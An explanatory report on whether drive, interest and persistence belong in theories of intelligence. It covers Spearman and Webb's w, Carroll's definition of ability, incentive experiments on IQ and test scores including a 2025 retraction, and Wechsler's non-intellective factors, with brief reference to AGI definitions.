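# Motivation in psychometric theories of intelligence and in definitions of AGI

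## Conation, cognition and the structure of intelligence tests

An intelligence test is a set of short problems, such as defining words, completing patterns, doing sums or repeating strings of digits, given under standard conditions. Psychologists compare a person's score with other people's and treat it as a measure of mental ability. The score gives much less information about what the person wants, or how long they will persist with a hard problem when nobody is watching. Several leading psychologists held that drive, interest and persistence belong in an account of intelligence, but the standard classification of human mental abilities leaves them out. This disagreement now also matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with roughly the mental range of a person, because some definitions of AGI take their list of abilities from that classification.

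### Knowing, feeling and striving

The vocabulary of the dispute is older than intelligence tests. According to Ernest Hilgard's *The trilogy of mind* (1980), German psychologists of the eighteenth century divided the mind into cognition (knowing), affect (feeling) and conation (striving), and psychologists in nineteenth-century Scotland adopted the division. Charles Spearman, the English psychologist who introduced the idea of a general factor in intelligence, illustrated it in *The Abilities of Man* (1927) with a scene from *Oliver Twist*. Fagin uses cognition when he sees Oliver, remembers the boy's attempt to escape and notices a club in the fireplace. His anger is affect, and his desire to punish Oliver and his picking up the club are conation.

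"Conation" has since dropped out of ordinary use. Huitt and Cain's *An Overview of the Conative Domain* (2005) attributes the decline to psychologists' growing attention to outward behaviour and cognition. Those who still use the word disagree on its scope. The American Psychological Association's dictionary makes conation a part of motivation, whereas the educational psychologist Richard Snow used it for the whole of striving, which he divided into motivation and volition. Snow's usage is more helpful because it separates deciding to do something from keeping at it.

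A student, Ruth, is thinking of enrolling in a hard statistics course. Her interest in the subject is why she reads about polling errors unprompted. Her motivation is whatever leads her to commit to the course, which includes her interest, her need for the credit and her belief that she can pass. Someone with no interest might enrol for the credit alone. Volition matters once she has enrolled. It affects whether she keeps doing the problem sets when they take up her weekends, puts her phone in another room and goes back to the chapter after a bad mark. Her personality is broader than any of these and changes more slowly. If she is conscientious, she probably pays her bills on time as well, whereas her interest in statistics doesn't indicate whether she would like French.

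In *The Cognitive-Affective-Motivation Model of Learning (CAMML)*, the school psychologist Kevin McGrew (2022) treats personality as a distant influence that affects learning mostly through motives and self-management, which are closer to the task. Before a student commits, a wish becomes a want and then an intention. After the student commits, a step McGrew compares to crossing the Rubicon, volition takes over.

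Conation and cognition are harder to separate in real cases. Ruth's belief that she can pass is a judgement, and so part of cognition, but it is also one of her reasons for enrolling. Huitt and Cain give this difficulty as one reason why research on conation has lagged behind research on thought and emotion.

### How a set of tests yields factors

The map of mental abilities came out of correlations. A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall in perfect step. Suppose a thousand people take four tests, with these (invented) results:

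| | Pattern puzzles | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Digit recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern puzzles | – | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Vocabulary | 0.72 | – | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic | 0.63 | 0.56 | – | 0.42 |
| Digit recall | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | – |

Squaring the correlation between two tests gives the share of the variance (the spread of people's scores) in one test that the other accounts for. The correlation of 0.72 between puzzles and vocabulary means that each accounts for about half of the variance in the other (0.72² = 0.52). A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 per cent. "Accounts for" here refers to prediction and does not imply causation.

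According to McGrew, about two-thirds of pupils with the same IQ have achievement scores within 11 points of the expected score. On the usual scale, with a standard deviation of 15, that spread implies a correlation of about 0.68 between IQ and achievement. IQ would then explain less than half the variance in achievement, leaving room for other influences.

Every correlation in the table is positive, meaning that people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, as in real test batteries. Factor analysis explains such a pattern with fewer quantities than there are tests. Here one factor is enough. If a single factor underlies all four tests, the correlation between any two should be the product of their loadings, which are their correlations with the factor. With loadings of 0.9 for puzzles, 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for digit recall, the correlation between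 puzzles and vocabulary should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, as it is in the table. The other five correlations also match.

Spearman could check whether one factor explains the correlations among any four tests without calculating factor loadings. He split the tests into two pairs, multiplied the two pairs' correlations, and subtracted the product for a different pairing of the same tests. If one factor explains all the correlations, the result, which he called the tetrad difference, is zero apart from sampling error. In the table, 0.72 × 0.42 and 0.63 × 0.48 both equal 0.3024, so their difference is zero.

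A test of general knowledge with a loading of 0.7 should have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 with vocabulary. If the observed correlation is 0.75, the two tests share something that the others lack, and the analyst adds a narrower factor for it, in this case something like acquired verbal knowledge.

The factor common to all the tests is *g*, the general factor. Psychologists long disagreed about the narrower factors. *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence* describes how L. L. Thurstone, an American psychologist, rejected a single general ability and proposed seven "primary mental abilities" instead, among them verbal comprehension, memory and inductive reasoning. Raymond Cattell, a student of Spearman's, divided general ability into fluid and crystallized intelligence. Fluid intelligence (Gf) is the ability to reason about new problems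 without relying on prior knowledge. Crystallized intelligence (Gc) is the knowledge and skill a person has gained through schooling, experience and culture. Ruth uses Gf when she meets an unfamiliar kind of problem, and Gc when she remembers what a standard deviation is.

Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory combines Cattell's scheme, which John Horn extended, with John Carroll's 1993 work. It arranges abilities in three levels, with *g* at the top. The middle level holds the broad abilities, usually about eight, though *Giftedness* describes an updated version with sixteen. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* lists fluid reasoning, comprehension and knowledge (Gc), working memory, learning efficiency, retrieval fluency, visual processing, auditory processing and processing speed. The bottom level holds more than 80 narrow abilities, such as knowledge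 of words or skill at deduction.

The label "Cattell–Horn–Carroll" suggests more agreement than there was. The test author Richard Woodcock arranged it with Horn and Carroll in 1999 so that people working on two overlapping test projects had a common term. McGrew, who worked with both men, reports in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (2023) that neither liked the impression that their theories had merged. Horn thought *g* was a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain. Carroll defended *g*, but conceded in print that it might be a "mathematical artifact". McGrew therefore separates psychometric *g*, the largest single source of shared variance in a set of cognitive tests, from theoretical *g*, the still unidentified brain mechanism that might produce it.

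Conation could affect test scores without appearing as a separate factor. Factor analysis sorts only the measures researchers include, so a battery of reasoning and memory tests will not produce a separate "persistence" factor. But if some people try harder than others on every test, differences in effort alone would raise all the correlations between the tests, and part of what analysts call *g* would be effort.

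### Binet, Spearman and Webb on striving

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, who devised the first practical intelligence scale in Paris in 1905, described thinking four years later in an essay on people with intellectual disabilities. The English translation, *The Intelligence of the Feeble-Minded* (Binet and Simon, 1916), says that an act of thought has a direction, an adaptation and a correction. Direction is needed because someone who sees a 3 written above a 7 could add, subtract or multiply, and to add them must keep that aim in mind until the sum is done. Adaptation is trying out means until one fits the goal, and correction is checking the result. Binet and Simon held that a superior intelligence differs from an inferior one partly in direction, which can be more or less complex and persistent.

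So Binet's list includes persistence, but only for minutes and on a task that somebody else has set, which is quite different from Ruth's fifth week. One of the patients, Denise, was listening to Binet and Simon until a bird flew past in the garden, and then she forgot them. They admitted that they could hardly tell whether her attention or her memory had failed. They separated intelligence from the choice of goals, writing that "the end is chosen by our tendencies" while intelligence combines the means. The separation was incomplete, since they also held that correcting oneself takes judgement to notice a wrong movement and will to stop it. In another passage, reprinted in the British magazine The Psychologist, they gave "initiative" as another name for the judgement at the core of intelligence.

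Writers on motivation sometimes cite Spearman for support as well. McGrew quotes him as saying that cognition cannot be treated apart from conation and affect because they are "inseparable aspects" of one individual. Those words appear in Spearman's book, but as an objection that he goes on to reject. He replies that every science has to take its subject apart before putting it together again, and that a person's cognitive ability is an instrument "at the disposal of any of his conative activities". On this view, cognitive ability can be measured without asking what the person wants to use it for.

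Spearman took seriously the possibility that *g* was really effort, and said that such a finding would be revolutionary. After reviewing the experiments then available, he decided that effort made little difference to a properly measured *g*. But he could not use *g* to explain how people use the word "intelligent", and for that he turned to a study by his former student Edward Webb.

Webb studied 200 men, with an average age of 21, at a London teacher training college, and a further group of 140 boys. The students took tests of *g*. For several months, without the men's knowledge, two prefects watched each group of twenty and then rated every man from −3 to +3 on some forty traits. The prefects were fellow students and did not confer. Four of the ratings looked like kinds of intelligence: profoundness, quickness, common sense and originality. If all four reflected only *g*, they should have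 passed the tetrad check together with the test scores and examination marks. They failed it badly, with one tetrad difference of 0.48, about sixteen times its probable error.

In *Character and Intelligence* (1915), Webb picked out eight traits, including perseverance in the face of obstacles, conscientiousness, trustworthiness and, at the opposite pole, readiness to become angry. After statistically removing the influence of *g*, he found that what remained pointed to a single further factor, which he named *w*. He tentatively described it as "persistence of motives", a consistency of action that comes from the will.

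In Spearman's tables of Webb's results, perseverance in the face of obstacles correlated 0.28 with the test of *g*, 0.41 with examination marks and 0.72 with rated profoundness. These correlations correspond to about 8, 17 and 52 per cent of the variance. The students whom the prefects thought deep were largely those who kept going, but perseverance was only weakly related to test scores. Spearman concluded that what people mean by intelligence includes a good deal more than *g*. Part of the remainder was a quickness and freshness of mind that Maxwell Garnett had extracted from the same data and labelled *c*. The rest was *w*, which Spearman called "not cognitive at all, but conative".

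The evidence for *w* is weaker than that for *g*. Thurstone, reviewing *Character and Intelligence*, complained that Webb's crucial table covered only eight of the forty traits, and wanted the factor derived from a fuller list. The ratings are also open to doubt. After correction for unreliability, profoundness and common sense correlated at 1.00, which suggests that the prefects were not telling them apart. A prefect who approved of a student would tend to rate him high on conscientiousness and trustworthiness and low on bad temper, which is close to the pattern Webb found. Spearman knew of this kind of bias but did not think it seriously affected the results. Rating independently would not have removed the bias if both prefects liked the same men.

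Even with better data than Webb's, we would still have to choose whether to treat motivation as part of intelligence, a cause of it, or a condition for showing it. Suppose Ruth and a classmate reason equally well on the first day of the course, and a year later Ruth knows far more statistics because she kept at it. One could say that she was more intelligent from the start because persistence is an element of intelligence, which is close to what David Wechsler came to believe. Her persistence may instead have made her more intelligent over the year by adding to her Gc. Or the two may still be equally intelligent, and Ruth has merely put her ability to use.

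## Ability as best performance, and how much effort changes test scores

Psychologists who want to keep motivation out of intelligence usually define ability as what people can do when they try. Lee Cronbach, an American psychologist who wrote a standard textbook on testing, used this idea to divide tests into two kinds. Tests of maximal performance, such as intelligence tests, measure how well people can do, so the examiner encourages them to earn the best score they can. Tests of typical performance, such as personality questionnaires, concern "not what the person can do but what he does", as Klehe and Latham quote Cronbach in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (2008). Ruth's supervised statistics exam measures something close to her maximal performance, while how much she reads about statistics in an ordinary week is typical performance.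 Phillip Ackerman later made typical performance central to a theory of how adults acquire knowledge.

Paul Sackett and two colleagues applied the distinction to jobs in 1988. They argued that workers perform near their maximum when they know someone is assessing them, have been told to try hard, and only have to keep it up for a short time. Nearly everyone tries under those conditions, so the remaining differences in performance are mostly due to ability.

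Klehe and Latham tested this on 167 business students in Canada. Classmates anonymously rated each student as a team member, once for ordinary work during a term and once for a five-day period of maximal performance. Tests of knowledge and skill predicted both ratings. Interviews about what the students had chosen to do in past situations, or would choose to do in future ones, predicted only the ratings of ordinary work. Only 79 students were interviewed, which could have been too few to detect a weak influence of motivation on maximal performance.

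John Carroll built the same idea into his 1993 definition of ability. He defined an ability as the level of difficulty at which a person can just succeed on a defined class of tasks when all the conditions appear favourable. Suppose Ruth can always repeat five digits, manages seven about half the time and hardly ever manages nine. Her threshold of about seven digits is the measure of her ability. If she gets stuck at five because builders are drilling next door, the examiner should test her again when the drilling stops rather than conclude that her memory has got worse.

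On Carroll's definition, boredom is an unfavourable test condition, just as the noise of drilling is. Effort is a condition of measurement, not part of the ability being measured. (David Wechsler, who devised the most widely used intelligence tests, came to disagree.) But Carroll required only that conditions *appear* favourable, and a lack of effort is harder for an examiner to detect than the noise of a drill.

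### The incentive experiments and their retraction

Examiners try to get people to do their best. The manual for one of Wechsler's scales for children advises them to answer "I can't" with "Just try it", and test designers put the easy questions first to keep up morale. Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues (2011), in *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing*, doubted this was enough, especially in research, where participants gain nothing from a high score. They quoted Edward Thorndike, an early American authority on mental measurement, who complained in 1904 that "we rarely know the relation of any person's effort to his maximum possible effort".

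Their article, which they retracted in 2025, contained two studies. One was a meta-analysis that statistically pooled earlier experiments, covering 46 samples with 2,008 participants, from articles and dissertations going back to 1936. In each experiment, some participants could earn money, sweets or tokens by doing well on an intelligence test, and others took it in the ordinary way. Those who could earn rewards scored 0.64 standard deviations higher on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.39 to 0.89).

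An effect of 0.64 standard deviations equals 9.6 IQ points, because the IQ scale has a standard deviation of 15. It would raise a person's score from 100, the average, to about 110, or from the 50th percentile to about the 74th. This conversion assumes that scores in the experiments were as spread out as scores in the general population, because the 0.64 is the difference between the groups divided by the spread within them. In a class whose scores had a standard deviation of only 10, the same effect would equal 6.4 points.

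The effect was larger in samples with below-average IQs (0.94) than in those with above-average ones (0.26). It also grew with the size of the reward, from 0.16 for small rewards to 1.63 for large ones. Together, these results seemed to show that people with low scores had often not been trying, and that they showed more of their ability when they stood to gain more.

But some of the data were probably invented. The meta-analysis included a 1978 article by Stephen Breuning and William Zella, who reported that record albums, tickets to sporting events and portable radios had raised the IQ scores of high school students in special education classes. A US government inquiry concluded in 1987 that Breuning had fabricated results in ten other articles. According to Retraction Watch's *More than three decades after misconduct ruling, researcher’s IQ test paper* (2025), Zella had only analysed the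 data, and he agreed with the psychologist Russell Warne that the study had probably never happened. The journal retracted the article in December 2024.

Duckworth, Quinn and their co-author Donald Lynam then recalculated the average without it. As Retraction Watch reported in *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025), the effect shrank but remained statistically significant. The bigger problem was publication bias, which arises when experiments that find nothing go unpublished, so the published ones exaggerate the effect. Only one of four statistical checks had pointed to this bias in 2011, but all four did in the new analysis.

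The authors corrected for this with trim-and-fill, which estimates the missing results and recalculates the average with them included. Their retraction notice, which Timothy Bates quotes in *Is trying harder enough* (2025), gave a corrected effect of 0.16, or 2.4 IQ points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Trim-and-fill is rough when experiments differ as much as these did, so 0.16 is also imprecise. The separate estimate for below-average samples was probably affected most, since Breuning's supposed students were in special education.

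### The boys on video

The researchers found nothing to correct in the article's other study, which had nothing to do with Breuning, but they withdrew it because the article as a whole had changed so much. The study followed 251 boys from Pittsburgh who had taken a short form of Wechsler's children's test at an average age of twelve and a half. Three trained raters, who did not know the boys' IQs, watched 15 minutes of video of each boy taking the test and looked for signs of low motivation, such as refusing a task, asking to end the session or answering "I don't know" almost at once. Boys who seemed more motivated tended to have higher IQs, with a correlation of 0.25 after allowing for race, family structure and social background.

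Duckworth and colleagues then looked at the boys' outcomes by their mid-twenties and estimated how much of IQ's power to predict them came from the traits behind the boys' effort on the test. The table gives the percentage of variance in each outcome that each predictor accounted for.

| Outcome | IQ score | Intelligence, with motivation removed | Traits behind test motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
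| School performance in adolescence | 40.1 | 31.0 | 9.2 |
| Years of education | 15.2 | 11.1 | 4.9 |
| Employment in adulthood | 5.0 | 1.6 | 8.1 |
| Criminal convictions by age 26 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 5.2 |

Most of the link between IQ and schooling remained after the adjustment. The links with employment and crime were weak to begin with and mostly disappeared. It seems plausible that a boy who won't cooperate with an examiner for an hour will later have trouble with employers, however well he can reason.

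A boy who finds the questions too hard says "I don't know" quickly and wants to leave, just as an unmotivated boy does. The statistical model attributed everything that the ratings and the IQ scores had in common to motivation. If some boys gave up because they were failing, part of that overlap was due to ability, and the third column of the table understates how much intelligence predicted.

### Paying students in the United States and Shanghai

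Random assignment avoids this problem, because the researcher decides who gets the extra reason to try. Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Success in Education*, used it to test whether American teenagers do badly in international comparisons partly because they don't try. They gave students in two American and four Shanghai high schools a 25-minute mathematics test with 25 questions from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds' skills. In the 2012 survey, Shanghai ranked first in mathematics and the United States 36th.

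Just before the test, students in the paid groups received an envelope with $25, or the equivalent in Chinese currency. They would lose a dollar for every question they got wrong or left blank. The students had not known about the money beforehand, so it could not have affected how much they studied.

The final sample was 447 American and 656 Shanghai students, according to Gneezy's entry in a trial registry (2018). Without payment, the Americans averaged about 10 correct answers and the Shanghai students between 20 and 21. The payment raised American scores by 1.4 to 1.6 questions, or 0.20 to 0.23 standard deviations, according to a 2017 working paper by Gneezy, List and colleagues on the same American students. Shanghai scores hardly changed, either among the 280 students tested by the time of that paper or in the larger final sample.

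The American students seem to have thought harder when paid. Without payment, they left many questions blank in the second half of the test. Payment raised the share of those later questions that they attempted by about 10 percentage points. The share of their attempts that were correct also rose, by about 4 points, whereas it would have fallen if they had only been guessing more.

Paying the weakest students did little to raise their scores. They too attempted more questions, but apparently did not know enough mathematics to answer them correctly. Scores rose most among students close to the American average, which fits poorly with the retracted meta-analysis's claim that incentives help low scorers most.

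Gneezy and colleagues calculated that effects of this size would raise the United States from 36th to 19th in the 2012 PISA mathematics ranking. The calculation assumes that students in other countries would try as hard as before. The two American schools, a private boarding school and a large public school, were not a national sample, and the researchers registered the trial only after collecting the data.

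It is also unclear why Shanghai students did not respond to the money. They may already have been doing their best, as the researchers believed. They also had less room to improve because they already got so many answers right, but in the working paper the largest gain in Shanghai was at the highest-scoring school, which counts against this explanation. Or the money may have meant less to them. Medvedev, Davenport and colleagues (2024) found that money has a greater advantage over psychological incentives in Western, industrialised cultures than elsewhere.

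### Adults who were already trying

The best recent evidence on intelligence tests comes from adult volunteers, and the effects are small. Bates and Gignac (2022), in *Effort impacts IQ test scores in a minor way*, ran six studies with 4,208 participants. In three, they asked participants how hard they had tried, and the answers correlated about 0.28 with scores, accounting for 8 per cent of the variance. In the other three, with 1,201 participants, they randomly chose who was offered money. No single experiment produced a statistically significant gain, and larger sums worked no better than smaller ones. Together, the three experiments gave an effect of 0.166 standard deviations, or about 2.5 IQ points.

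Even the correlation of 0.28 may exaggerate the influence of effort, because people who have just done well on a test are likely to say that they tried hard. In *Is trying harder enough*, Bates had 393 adults rate their effort both before and after a 90-second reasoning test. The later ratings correlated 0.24 with scores, and the earlier ones only 0.03.

Bates then ran two experiments with a different puzzle, in which people imagine folding and punching a sheet of paper. Everyone took one version of the test, and Bates offered half of them £2 to beat that score on a second version. The analysis used the offer as an "instrument", meaning something assigned at random that changes effort and can affect scores only through effort. Dividing the offer's effect on scores by its effect on effort gives the effect of effort on scores. For example, if an offer raised effort by 0.2 standard deviations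 and scores by 0.05, one standard deviation of effort would raise scores by 0.25 standard deviations.

The offer raised self-reported effort in both experiments. In the experiment with 500 adults, the estimated effect of effort on scores was close to zero (0.04). In the one with 1,237 adults, it was 0.27, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.62. Bates concluded that effort does not raise cognitive scores and suggested that this might be a general law of cognition.

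The larger experiment cannot support so strong a conclusion. Its interval includes zero, but also effects well above 0.2, the most that Bates had said in advance would count as small. Its effort ratings also correlated 0.36 with scores on the second test, even though people gave the ratings before taking it. Perhaps they based them on how the first version had gone. But in the smaller experiment, ratings made at the same point correlated only 0.09 with scores, so the two experiments agree less than their shared conclusion suggests.

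By contrast, Harrison, Ross and Swarthout (2026), in *Gender, confidence, and the mismeasure of intelligence, competitiveness, and literacy*, found that two changes to testing affect measured intelligence, particularly for women: measuring how confident people are in each answer, and paying them for responding truthfully. This counts against the idea that incentives never matter, but it is not a direct test of trying harder, because the payments rewarded honesty about confidence as well as right answers.

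### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how hard people were trying before anyone offered them money, since the offer can only add effort that was missing. Bates's participants had signed up for paid research on a website that records complaints against participants. In the first two studies, they rated their effort after the test at 21 or 22 out of 25. American teenagers who had to sit a mathematics test that didn't count had less reason to try.

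Test length probably matters too. The paper-folding test lasted three minutes, and almost anyone can concentrate for that long. The American students did well in the first half of a 25-minute test but did worse in the second. A full intelligence test often takes an hour or more, so results from short online tests may underestimate how much effort affects scores on a full test. On the other hand, an examiner giving a test in person can notice when someone's attention drifts.

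When admission or a job depends on a test, a low score is less likely to mean that the person didn't try. Duckworth and colleagues cite a study in which job applicants reported more motivation on employment tests than people who already had the job did, a difference of 0.92 standard deviations.

The correlation between effort and scores includes the effect of ability on effort, such as when failing discourages people, so it is usually larger than the effect of making people try harder. An experiment isolates the latter effect, but only for the extra effort that the researchers induced. If £2 barely changes how hard people work, the experiment provides little evidence about someone who refuses to work at all.

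For adults who take a test willingly, the best estimate seems to be that effort changes scores by about 2 or 3 IQ points, though the effect could be zero. For unwilling teenagers on a long test with nothing at stake, the effect is probably larger and certainly varies more between people. This variation matters more than the average effect, because comparisons between people would be unaffected if everyone lost three points through boredom, but are misleading when one group tries and another doesn't.

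These figures also bear on Spearman's worry that *g* might really be effort. Suppose the whole correlation of 0.28 were causal, and effort affected every test equally and was unrelated to ability. By the rule for multiplying loadings, effort would then add 0.28 × 0.28 = 0.08 to the correlation between any two tests. Correlations in real test batteries are usually several times larger than that. So effort could inflate *g* a little among adult volunteers, but could not produce most of it. The inflation would be greater in a group that included many people who had given up.

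None of this requires a change in Carroll's definition. If American students answered more questions correctly minutes after receiving an envelope of money, they must already have been able to answer them, because the money taught them no mathematics. The unpaid test had therefore underestimated what they could do. Effort can affect a score without being part of the ability, just as noise from drilling next door can. Even if the original estimate of 9.6 IQ points had stood, it would have shown that many scores were poor measures of ability, but it would not have settled whether the readiness to try is part of intelligence.

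The definition is harder to apply to work that takes months. An examiner can keep someone trying for three minutes with a little encouragement or £2, and then assume they did their best. Nobody can do that for the whole of Ruth's statistics course. We could still ask how much she would learn with constant effort, but we could only observe her in terms when her effort sometimes flagged.

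## Wechsler's definition of intelligence and his non-intellective factors

David Wechsler became known for tests of maximal performance, but he thought intelligence included the drive and persistence people show outside the testing room. Wechsler (1896–1981) moved from Romania to New York at age six and gave intelligence tests to American army recruits during the First World War. Martín Jorge (2012) recounts in *The Bellevue Intelligence Tests (Wechsler, 1939)* that some recruits did very badly on the tests although they managed well in everyday life. In clinical practice, Wechsler later saw patients with acceptable scores whose daily lives were in disorder.

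In 1932 Wechsler became chief psychologist at Bellevue, a psychiatric hospital in New York, and in 1939 he published his own test for people aged 10 to 60. According to *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, his scales have been the most popular IQ tests worldwide for more than half a century. The first scale was accompanied by a book, *The Measurement of Adult Intelligence*, which on its first page defines intelligence much more broadly than the test could measure.

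### The clauses of the definition

Wechsler defined intelligence as a capacity "to act purposefully, to think rationally and to deal effectively with his environment". He called it aggregate because it consists of distinguishable abilities, and global because it characterises a person's behaviour as a whole. But he denied that it was simply the sum of a person's intellectual abilities, because people also differ in how well they combine those abilities and in how much drive they have. Having more of one ability also stops helping after a point. We need a reasonably good memory to get through life, but an extraordinary one adds little.

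The word "capacity" in Wechsler's definition refers to what people can do now, not to what they might do one day or might have done with better schooling. Turkheimer points out in *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity* that Wechsler had already treated it as another word for ability in 1935. Turkheimer says an IQ is more like the number of suitcases in a car's boot now than the amount of luggage the boot could hold.

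"To think rationally" requires the least beyond reasoning ability, but it does require something more, because people who can reason well don't always do so. In *Une étude critique de la théorie de D. Wechsler* (1948), a master's thesis that goes through the definition almost word by word, Joly noted that tiredness, prejudice and passion interfere with thinking. On a literal reading of the definition, whatever keeps them in check would be part of intelligence.

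Wechsler's phrase "to deal effectively with his environment" makes intelligence depend partly on results. If two people both work out that they can't afford a loan and one takes it anyway, that person has dealt less effectively with his environment. Wechsler thought that the capacity to avoid mischief and the ability to work persistently at a task should count as much as defining words and seeing analogies. He called his definition biological in the widest sense, which prompted Joly to ask whether mushrooms and molluscs, which also adapt to their surroundings, have intelligence. A more serious difficulty is that results depend on the environment as well as the person. If Ruth drops her statistics course because her father falls ill, she has coped less well with the course, but we wouldn't say that she has become less intelligent.

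The clause "to act purposefully" brings in conation most directly, since someone may reason well and still pursue no goal. Joly found that it overlaps with both of the other clauses, because thinking is something a person does and anyone who acts for a purpose is already dealing with an environment.

Joly also considered a narrower interpretation, in which the three clauses correspond to Edward Thorndike's three types of intelligence: abstract (handling symbols), practical (handling objects) and social (handling people). But Wechsler did not believe in separate intelligences. He regarded social intelligence as general intelligence applied to social situations. Joly therefore settled on the broad interpretation, in which intelligence is the whole set of personal characteristics that make someone effective.

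### Equal IQs and unequal lives

Wechsler's main argument came from the clinic. It has four steps:

1. People with the same IQ can differ greatly in how well they cope with life.
2. Coping well with life is part of being intelligent.
3. So intelligence includes something that an IQ leaves out.
4. What it leaves out is drive, persistence and other non-intellective factors.

Wechsler gave the example of deciding whether to commit a child to an institution for "mental defectives", as people then called them. He wrote that one child with an IQ of 75 might clearly belong there, while another with the same IQ, or one five or ten points lower, clearly did not.

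Wechsler's argument depends mostly on the second step, which he supported mainly by appealing to what clinicians already assumed. He anticipated the objection that a diagnosis of mental deficiency is partly a social judgement, and replied that social adaptation is itself a sign of intelligence. But by around 1960, as Martín Jorge describes, the American association responsible for diagnostic standards held that clinicians should assess intelligence and adaptation to everyday life separately. A clinician following those standards could accept all of Wechsler's observations about the two children and still say that they were equally intelligent.

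Someone who accepts the second step can also doubt the fourth, because something other than drive could explain why the two children differ, such as measurement error. If an IQ test has a reliability of 0.95, meaning that scores on two equivalent versions correlate at 0.95, the typical error in a score is 15 × √(1 − 0.95), or about 3.4 points. Two children who both score 75 could therefore easily differ by five points in the ability the test measures. They could also have reached the same total in different ways, one with a good vocabulary and poor reasoning and the other the reverse. Or one could have a more patient family. Drive is a plausible explanation, but Wechsler needed evidence to distinguish it from these others, and he looked for it in factor analysis.

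### Alexander's X and Z

The evidence came from *Intelligence, Concrete and Abstract* (1935), a monograph by the British psychologist W. P. Alexander. Alexander wanted to know whether verbal and practical intelligence were separate capacities or, as Spearman's theory implied, essentially the same one. He found that a single factor ran through all the tests of intelligence but did not fully explain their correlations. The verbal tests shared a further factor, and so did the practical tests, yet verbal and practical ability still correlated at about 0.50. A recent article, *Accounting for Intraindividual Profiles in the Wechsler Intelligence Scales Improves the Prediction of School Performance*, credits Alexander with an early version of the three-level structure that Carroll later proposed.

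A considerable part of the correlations remained after these factors were removed. Alexander attributed this remainder to two other broad factors, X and Z. Wechsler wrote that these covered interest in the tasks, persistence in tackling them, and the desire to succeed, and that they were "not directly measurable".

Wechsler developed the idea in two short papers. According to Martín Jorge, he estimated in 1940 that intelligence tests account for 50 to 70 per cent of intelligent behaviour and attributed the rest to non-intellective factors. In the 1943 paper he defined these factors as all the affective and conative abilities that enter into a person's overall behaviour. The EI Consortium's *What is emotional intelligence* quotes him as maintaining that they were "not only admissible but necessary" as factors of general intelligence. He also used the expression "non-intellective intelligence".

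His choice of the word "abilities" matters because, if persistence is an ability, a theory of abilities can include it without becoming a theory of personality. But persistence is an unusual ability, because someone who doesn't persist may still be able to. When Ruth fails to repeat nine digits, we conclude that she can't, but if she stops doing her problem sets in the fifth week, she may be unable to keep going or may have decided that the course isn't worth her weekends.

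### Testing the argument from unexplained variance

Wechsler's second argument starts from the premise that intellectual factors explain only part of the variance in intelligence test scores. Alexander's results suggest that interest and persistence explain the rest. Since they affect measures of intelligence, Wechsler concludes that they belong to intelligence.

The four invented tests from earlier in the report show that the variance *g* leaves unexplained need not come from a shared trait such as persistence. Their loadings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The squares of these loadings average 0.575, so *g* accounts for 57.5 per cent of a test's variance on average, which is within Wechsler's range of 50 to 70 per cent. The remaining 42.5 per cent cannot come from a trait that some of the tests share, because such a trait would have raised the correlations between those tests above what *g*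 predicts, and *g* explained every correlation in that table exactly.

Suppose we also know how reliable each test is. The unreliable part of its variance is error, from lucky guesses, lapses of attention and the particular questions chosen. Whatever remains is specific to the test, meaning that it is stable but none of the other tests shares it. With invented reliabilities of 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the variance divides like this:

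| Test | *g* | Error | Specific to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern puzzles | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Vocabulary | 64% | 10% | 26% |
| Arithmetic | 49% | 15% | 36% |
| Digit recall | 36% | 20% | 44% |

Nearly half the variance in digit recall is specific to that test. The obvious explanation is a knack for holding numbers in mind, a cognitive ability that only one of the tests draws on. Some of the variance could also be motivational, if certain people find repeating digits very dull.

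Wechsler would not have accepted this alternative, because he thought that the specific factors in Spearman's theory were themselves non-intellective. Joly considered this a plain misreading. In *The Abilities of Man*, Spearman had listed four factors that influence all cognitive activity and classed only one of them, provisionally called self-control, as non-intellective. Wechsler instead counted only *g* and the group factors, such as verbal ability, as intellectual. Joly also found this contradictory, because Spearman's group factors were just overlaps between specific factors, so Wechsler could not call the group factors intellectual and the specific ones non-intellective. In a 1941 review, the psychologist E. E. Cureton had also complained that Wechsler got badly bogged down in factor theory. If specific factors are non-intellective by definition, the leftover variance is no longer evidence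 that drive matters.

Alexander's own finding is harder to dismiss, because it concerned correlations that remained after accounting for *g*. Random error does not make two tests correlate, and neither does an ability that only one of them requires. If people who do better than *g* predicts on one test also tend to do so on another, the two tests share something, but the analysis doesn't identify what. When vocabulary and general knowledge correlated more closely than *g* predicted, acquired verbal knowledge seemed a natural name for the excess. A psychologist interested in motivation could have called it love of reading. To choose between the names, researchers would need to measure separately how much people like reading and check whether that correlates with the excess. Wechsler had no separate measure of interest or persistence to compare with X and Z.

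Joly's strongest objection is that Wechsler wrote as if the non-intellective factors X and Z were important in all measures of intelligence, although Alexander had stressed that they influenced school marks almost exclusively. Alexander's analysis included these marks as well as ability tests. Webb had similarly found, twenty years earlier, that perseverance correlated more strongly with examination marks than with tests of *g*. A mark reflects months of homework, so it is unsurprising that interest and persistence affect it more than they affect a few minutes of puzzles. Alexander's result is therefore good evidence that these factors matter for schoolwork, but little evidence that they explain the unexplained part of an intelligence test.

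Wechsler may also have been looking for motivation in the wrong part of the variance. Effort that raises scores on every test ends up mostly in *g*, so the leftover variance would contain only motivation that affects some tests more than others. The size of the leftover variance therefore doesn't show how much drive matters.

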